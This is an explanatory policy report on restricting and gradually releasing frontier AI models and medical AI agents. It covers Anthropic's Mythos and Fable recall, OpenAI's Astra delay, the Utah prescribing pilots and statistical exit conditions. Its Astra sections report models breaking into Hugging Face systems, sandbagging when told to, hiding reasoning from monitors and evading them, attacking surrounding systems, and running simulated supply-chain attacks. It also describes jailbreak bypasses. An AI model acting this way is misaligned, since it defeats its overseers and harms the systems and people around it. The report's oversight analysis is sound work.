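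Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. The research group combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organizations, published serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with an equal budget. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

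Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered. Users disagreed about this. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company XBOW found the model too literal and said it sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings. Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, saw a false alarm rate of about 30% across its products with Mythos and two other models, though the rate fell as the company adapted the models to its systems.

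AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports an independent test in which Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would normally set off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

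Restricting the model might have been right even if Anthropic exaggerated the model's cyber capabilities. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, is evenly split on whether it did, but argues that society should respond to what a model can do and to the overall trend, however far ahead of other models it is. This is a good reason for companies to fix their software quickly, but a weaker reason to withhold one model if attackers can get similar help elsewhere. GPT-5.5 was already public by the time of Epoch AI's review and matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, although harder tests showed a clear gap in writing exploits.

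### What had changed when Anthropic released Fable 5

By June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had announced two versions of one underlying model, which Epoch AI judged modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with new safeguards and gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking safeguards.

The main new safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. If a request concerned hacking, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

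Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours. If testers find such methods at a steady rate, that result rules out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 330 hours. This is weak assurance for a model with very many users, some of whom may be more skilled than the testers. AISI had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic aimed to make such jailbreaks so slow and costly to find that it could stop an attacker before they did much damage, but didn't claim that none existed.

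Three days later, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of this, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

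In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. It said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later supported part of this argument with tests, reporting that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

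Even so, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. When the controls were lifted, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

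Anthropic asked whether a bypass gives attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere, which is a better basis for a recall than whether a bypass exists. But Anthropic and the government hadn't agreed on that standard beforehand, and at first only Anthropic had tested whether Fable 5 met it. The company has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

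The recall also shows why customers need a fallback ready in advance. The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. A hospital whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost the model for 19 days, and would have needed a tested replacement model, or enough clerks to do the agent's work, that evening.

### Why OpenAI delayed Astra

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
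| Before 7 August | The Hugging Face incident, followed by a two-week pause in some frontier training |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra has Critical hacking ability, and pauses internal work that lacks stronger security |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model but limits advanced hacking functions |

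The delay followed an earlier failure, in which models that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face. Astra wasn't one of those models, but OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It held back some larger training runs for future Astra versions longer. On 28 August it restarted one of these larger runs, which now met the new safety and security requirements, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

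Based on later tests, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in if it had left them on. This is reassuring about customers' use of its models but not about future tests, because developers often turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had reached this conclusion only the night before. A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

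OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited access to networks and tools. Monitors began checking all of the model's work as an agent, including during training, and could call in a security team to interrupt it. OpenAI also voluntarily told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

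### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

Under a rule that required proof of danger, OpenAI could have continued as before until it had shown that Astra was Critical. It publicly confirmed that Astra was Critical 25 days after its warning, and in the meantime staff might have trained and run the model under weaker security. OpenAI instead acted on what it couldn't rule out, so it had stronger controls in place while it investigated. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, the company would have lost some time and money.

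The trigger works only if the company's tests can reveal the dangerous ability. A model that deliberately did badly on them could seem to lack it. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI told the model to answer questions about dangerous knowledge incorrectly and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught under 11% of these cases, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this without being told to. There is no sign that Astra did, and its high scores on the hacking tests are hard to fake, but a low score from a future model would be much less reliable.

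The trigger also stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the top of the tests, which may be happening in biology. OpenAI rated Astra High, the level below Critical, partly because it exceeded the warning level on three of four tests. However, two of those tests may now be too easy to be informative.

Harder tests were available for hacking. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark, but it may have remembered some of the published flaws. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. So OpenAI built a test from 20 newer flaws, where Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days that nobody had told it about. When experts tested Astra, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

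Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, reports a less extreme result in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular and OpenAI used different targets, so this doesn't disprove OpenAI's finding, but it suggests that Astra was close enough to the threshold for reasonable testers to disagree about whether it crossed it.

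### What OpenAI changed before the release

Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some prompts still got past the model, OpenAI also relied on classifiers, account restrictions and monitoring. It first limited advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later.

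OpenAI acknowledged that these limits also hinder people trying to fix flaws. But its researcher Fouad Matin, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, said the same abilities could make attackers more effective without adequate safeguards.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hacking ability shown in tests, though the policy required no delay | Hacking ability that OpenAI couldn't rule out, under a policy that required safeguards |
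| Length | 63 days until Fable 5 | 27 days from the warning to release |
| What the company restricted | Public access, but not use by its own staff | Internal work without stronger security, public release, and then advanced hacking functions |
| What lifted the restriction | New classifiers and monitoring of stored traffic | Stronger refusals, classifiers, monitoring and internal security |
| Who checked | Anthropic, with tests by the US government, AISI and private groups | OpenAI, with tests by Irregular, AISI and others |

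### Whether the delays reduced uncertainty

Anthropic's delay mostly gave the company and software makers time to prepare. Anthropic already believed in April that the model was dangerous in the wrong hands, and the model it released in June was at least as capable. By then it had built better safeguards and learned something about how well they resisted attack. Software companies had also found many flaws before the public got access to a model of this kind. Whether the surge in reported flaws came from a better model or from more spending hardly matters to them, because attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has installed the fix. But users take time to install fixes, and many would still have been exposed in June.

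OpenAI's delay did more to reduce uncertainty, since the company began it unsure whether Astra was Critical and ended it convinced. But its tests also uncovered a new problem, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

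OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that these results came largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. One of OpenAI's own experiments makes the first argument less reassuring. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy target, and in some runs mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything. In those runs, Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them.

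So OpenAI knew more about what Astra could do, but had less reason to trust one of its main ways of supervising it. The hospital's rule would keep an agent in that position restricted until the project team showed that other checks made up for the reduced trust in that method. OpenAI's policy left that judgment to the company, which decided the safeguards were sufficient.

### What outsiders found after Astra's release

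AISI had little time with Astra before the release. It found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. However, AISI couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors would work when Astra acted as an agent. Summaries of the model's reasoning, which AISI wanted to use for monitoring, were missing for up to 80% of the reasoning in long simulated attacks.

Astra's results in OpenAI's own tests of its conduct looked excellent. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a simulation to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very difficult task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

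AISI's results soon confirmed that this warning mattered. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects, without touching any real systems. The news came on 29 September, 26 days after the release. A somewhat longer delay might have let OpenAI see these results before deciding.

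On 1 December, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers tests of those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated company network. Security experts had reviewed the network, and it had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the three, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved the network.

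Breaking into a network like this comes close to OpenAI's description of Critical ability, so the August warning looks justified. The result is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI was right to release the model in September, because AISI switched off the safeguards against hacking, and the public version's safety depends on how well those safeguards work.

Critics had already raised that problem over an earlier OpenAI model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI replied that it had addressed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. But AISI hadn't been able to check that version properly, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. For Astra, OpenAI published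 much more of its evidence, including results that reflected badly on its monitoring. But it still decided for itself whether that evidence was good enough, and it released the model before AISI had finished testing it.

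## Deciding when to lift a restriction

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview without naming a test that its safeguards had to pass. When it released a similar model two months later, outsiders couldn't check whether it had met its own standard. The hospital can avoid this by writing down the conditions for lifting a restriction before the restriction begins, when nobody can yet choose a pass mark to fit the results.

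An exit condition has four parts: the evidence required, the next step up in autonomy, the event that sends the agent back a step, and a review date. If the group leaves out the next step, a team that has met the standard for 400 bookings a day may ask for 4,000. If it leaves out the event, staff have to argue during an incident about whether to pull the agent back. If it leaves out the date, the restriction can stay in place after everyone who remembers the reason for it has left.

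### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began letting an AI system prescribe acne treatments to adults in Utah without a doctor's visit. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face, and the system proposes a treatment or passes the case to a physician. Utah normally requires a license to practice medicine, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relaxed its rules for Nolla for twelve months in *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm.

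The company described three stages in a blog post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The last column adds the upper bound on the serious error rate, at 95% confidence, if no serious error has occurred by the end of the stage.

| Stage | What physicians do | Patients so far | Serious errors could still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | Two approve every prescription before it goes out | 100 | 3% of patients |
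| 2, at least eight weeks | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 500 | 0.6% |
| 3 | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every side effect or escalation | No set limit | Depends on the sample |

To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with physicians 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the AI must not miss any *hard stops*, the rules that make it block a prescription or hand the patient to a physician.

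After a critical failure, data breach or severe adverse event, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. Going from a 10% sample to full review would mean ten times as many reviews, so Nolla needs physicians available at short notice. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027 unless the state extends it.

Published accounts of the Utah pilot differ on some details. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third, while the state and the company both report weekly reviews and a monthly sample. The state's FAQ also lists good results "across hundreds of cases" as a condition for starting the second stage, although the first stage has only 100 patients. A hospital should keep one authoritative version of its conditions so that people don't quote whichever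 version suits them.

### What the counts can show

An AI that made a serious error in 1 case in 100 would have a 37% chance of completing the first stage without a serious error, but less than a 1% chance of completing 500 cases without one. The second stage therefore provides most of the statistical evidence.

These figures count errors in the AI's proposals. Counting only harm to patients would be misleading in the first stage, because two physicians can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it.

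The agreement target also allows more disagreement than it appears to, because if physicians disagree with the AI in 5 of the first 100 cases, the true rate could be about 10%. Disagreements also vary in seriousness, and preferring a different cream is much less serious than overlooking a pregnancy. Utah's pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, handles this better by rating the medical risk of each disagreement. In an early update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office reported that none had been rated above "minor-to-moderate".

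The record on hard stops may be the weakest. If only 5 of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the AI catches all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients in the future. If it catches 25 out of 25, it could still miss up to about 11%. Waiting for more pregnant patients to apply would be a poor way to gather more evidence. Testers can submit hundreds of invented patients instead, and the state has independent auditors stress-test the system's guardrails.

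Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). A clean record over that many cases would give a bound of 0.03%, far lower than the pilot can. But earlier cases can't show whether Utah's patients will take usable photographs and answer the questions honestly. The live stages are mainly useful for finding such problems, which tend to show up early if they are common.

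### Why the list of drugs matters more

A possible serious error rate of 3% would be alarming for most medicines, but it is easier to accept here because the AI can prescribe only a few treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't order oral medicines, hormones or isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The AI must also turn away minors, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

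A wrong choice from that list will usually irritate the skin or fail to clear the acne, and the patient can stop using the cream. This protection doesn't weaken as more patients are treated, and most of it doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. If the list included isotretinoin, the same three stages would seem reckless, because 500 clean cases would still be consistent with up to six serious errors per 1,000 patients.

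The list limits the harm from a treatment but not from a missed diagnosis. If the AI mistook a patient's skin cancer for acne, the cream it prescribed would be harmless, but treatment for the cancer would be dangerously delayed. The ban on treating pregnant patients also relies on them to report the pregnancy, since a face scan can't detect it.

Fadul hopes to extend the program to patients as young as 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control, which can cause rare but dangerous blood clots. Either change would alter the worst plausible outcome, so the record on acne shouldn't count for much. The office similarly asks for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

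### When easy cases make up the record

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out stages for the refill pilot much like Nolla's. Physicians would check renewals for the first 250 patients beforehand and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5–10% each month. But its list of about 200 drugs ran from cetirizine, for hay fever, to apixaban, a blood thinner. Spread evenly, 250 renewals would be little more than one per drug. In practice, most would probably have been for common drugs, so the AI could have moved to the next stage without ever handling some of the dangerous ones.

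The office has since changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. It also removed two drugs from the list. A clean record of 250 gives a bound of about 1.2% for each group, which is still modest but applies to the drugs in that group.

Keeping separate records for each kind of work, as the hospital does for bookings and urgent referrals, means waiting longer to collect enough cases of each. If a group of drugs makes up 2% of renewals, it takes 12,500 renewals to reach 250 in that group. For rare kinds of work, it may be more honest to leave the task with staff permanently than to wait for evidence that will never be available.

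### After a model update

A new version of the agent needs evidence of its own, but the hospital doesn't have to repeat every test in full. How much it repeats depends on the resources needed to gather each kind of evidence.

The archived referral letters are easy to reuse, so the team should run all 30,000 again. It should also add fresh letters, in case the supplier used the old ones to improve the new version.

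Bookings take more work to check, because several appointment times may be acceptable and a person has to judge the choice. The team can replay 20,000 past bookings through the new version, using the calendar as it stood at the time, and have clerks check only those where the new version chose differently from the old. If 5% differ, clerks would check 1,000 bookings, which takes about 33 hours instead of the 667 needed for all of them.

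A replay doesn't show how the new version behaves when a tool fails or the calendar changes halfway through a task, so the agent should also spend two weeks with a clerk approving every booking. At 400 bookings a day, that gives a sample of 4,000. If no more than 12 are wrong, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below the tolerated one in 200. If a new model arrives every three months, the agent would spend about 15% of its time under this supervision.

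All this depends on the hospital knowing about updates. The contract should require notice of each update and let the hospital keep the old version until the re-test is finished.

### Looking at the results too often

Suppose physicians disagree with an AI 10% of the time, and the AI needs 95% agreement to advance. If the state checks agreement only once, after 100 patients, the AI has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If the company may apply after every 20 patients, up to 100, the chance rises to about 45%, because a short lucky run is enough to pass. Fixing the length of a stage in advance prevents this.

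The hospital has a milder version of the problem. A team that aims for 30,000 letters without an error, then extends the test to 47,000 after one error and 63,000 after a second, gives the agent three chances to pass. An agent with a true error rate of exactly one in 10,000 would pass at one of those points about 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

*Sequential testing* lets people look whenever they like without this inflation. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the standard method during the Second World War. The team names an unacceptable error rate, here one in 10,000, and a good one, say one in 100,000. After *n* letters with *k* errors, it calculates how many times likelier that record would be from the unacceptable agent than from the good one:

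ratio ≈ 10^*k* × e^(−0.00009*n*).

The agent passes if the ratio falls to 1/20 and fails if it reaches 20. An agent with the unacceptable rate then has at most a 5% chance of passing, and one with the good rate has at most a 5% chance of failing, no matter how often the team checks the results.

| Errors so far | Letters needed with one planned look | Letters needed if the team can look at any time | Fails if the errors come within |
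|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 33,300 | – |
| 1 | 47,000 | 58,900 | – |
| 2 | 63,000 | 84,500 | 17,900 letters |

Looking at the results early requires extra letters, but the archive can easily supply them. A bad agent also fails sooner, which saves time.

Even with sequential testing, repeated attempts raise the chance that an inadequate agent passes. If the supplier adjusts the agent after each failure and tries again, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten versions will pass, even if they all misfile one letter in 10,000. The group could allow five attempts and require 99% confidence from each. A pass would then take about 46,000 clean letters. Each attempt needs new letters, because a pass on the old ones shows little more than that the supplier fixed the faults they exposed.

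### Harms too rare for a pilot

If a harm affects one patient in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that it won't appear in a pilot of 500 patients, and extending the pilot helps only if it becomes far longer. The hospital therefore has to limit the damage an error can do, look for milder errors with the same cause, and deliberately test rare conditions, such as the changed priority code.

Some harms are just slow to appear. If a delayed diagnosis takes three months to come to light, the group shouldn't count a referral as free of harm after one month. Nolla's minimums of four and eight weeks are long enough for side effects of a cream, but would be too short for a missed cancer.

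### Restrictions that never end

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state asking it to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state refused, noting in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every refill. That was a good reason not to stop the pilot, but it also suggests how a restriction can become permanent. While physicians review every refill, few people are in danger, and waiting to lift the restriction seems to have no downside.

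Keeping a restriction has real downsides, but often nobody has measured them. The office's early update on Doctronic reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits, because the office had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. At the hospital, everyone will know who signed if the director lifts a restriction and a patient is harmed, but nobody will ask why patients wait a little longer if it stays in place. The group should therefore record the restriction's burden from the first day, including clerks' hours and patients' waiting times, and report it to the board alongside the errors.

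Expiry dates help, but it matters whether the restriction or the permission expires. In Utah, permission for a pilot lasts at most twelve months, with up to two twelve-month extensions, after which the ordinary rules return unless someone has changed them. The law behind the program also expires, and in 2025 legislators moved that date to 1 July 2027, according to MultiState. Companies that want to continue therefore have a strong reason to produce evidence.

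If the restriction expired instead, a missed meeting would be enough to give the agent more autonomy. That might be acceptable for drafting letters, but not for urgent referrals. The hospital's rule already makes permissions lapse, and the group can add that any overdue decision about a restriction goes to the board, along with a list of the restriction's drawbacks. The director then has to explain what evidence is still missing, which creates slight pressure to act.

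### A schedule for the hospital

The schedule starts from the existing rule that a clerk approves each of 400 bookings a day. It assumes the clerks have passed their remaining oversight tests.

| Level | What the agent may do | What moves it up | What moves it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings 1 | Book 400 a day at one site, with a clerk approving each | Eight weeks, with at most 60 wrong in 16,000, and a drill in which staff notice a planted fault and stop the agent within half an hour | More than 60 wrong in eight weeks: staff book by hand |
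| Bookings 2 | Book 400 a day alone, with clerks checking five every half hour | Three months without being moved back | Ten wrong among a month's 1,600 checks |
| Bookings 3 | Book 1,200 a day at three sites, with clerks checking three every ten minutes | Only the board can add a level | The same error rate as for level 2 |
| Referrals 1 | Process copies of urgent letters while staff file the originals | 1,850 clean letters, clerks catching 72 planted errors in a row, a passed test with changed priority codes, and bookings at level 2 | – |
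| Referrals 2 | File typed urgent letters at one site, with a clerk approving each | A sequential test passed at 33,300 letters or more, and six months of live work with no misfiled letters | One misfiled letter gets past a clerk |
| Referrals 3 | File them alone, with a clerk reading each by the next day | Only the board can add a level | One misfiled letter |

The rule already written still applies at every level, with these additions:

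1. The director can move the agent up only one level at a time.
2. The agent stops at once if it moves or cancels another patient's appointment, or if its activity log goes missing.
3. A new model returns bookings to level 1 and referrals to copies until it has passed the re-tests.
4. If the director doesn't renew an approval before it lapses, the agent drops a level.
5. The director answers a request to move up within 30 days, or the request goes to the board.
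6. For six months after each promotion, the hospital keeps enough trained clerks to run the previous level.

At level 2, the agent makes 25 bookings between half-hourly checks in an eight-hour day, fewer than the 30 that the clerks can repair. If the volume tripled, checks would have to be every ten minutes to stay within the same limit. The monthly threshold of ten errors allows for some chance errors. An agent that gets one booking in 500 wrong would reach it in less than 0.2% of months, while an agent that gets one in 100 wrong would reach it in about 96% of months.

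For referrals, 1,850 letters without an error indicate that the agent's error rate is at most 0.2%, and 72 planted errors caught in a row indicate that the clerks miss at most 5%. The product is the tolerated rate of one in 10,000, with 95% confidence overall. This takes far fewer letters than the 30,000 needed to test that rate directly, but it assumes that clerks catch the agent's real mistakes as reliably as the planted ones. Both the agent and the clerks might misread a badly written letter, so staff keep handling handwritten letters until those have their own test record.

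An agent that meets the standard could still misfile a single letter through bad luck. But restoring the restriction does little harm, because patients wait only until a clerk has approved the filing, and the staff can meanwhile find out what went wrong.
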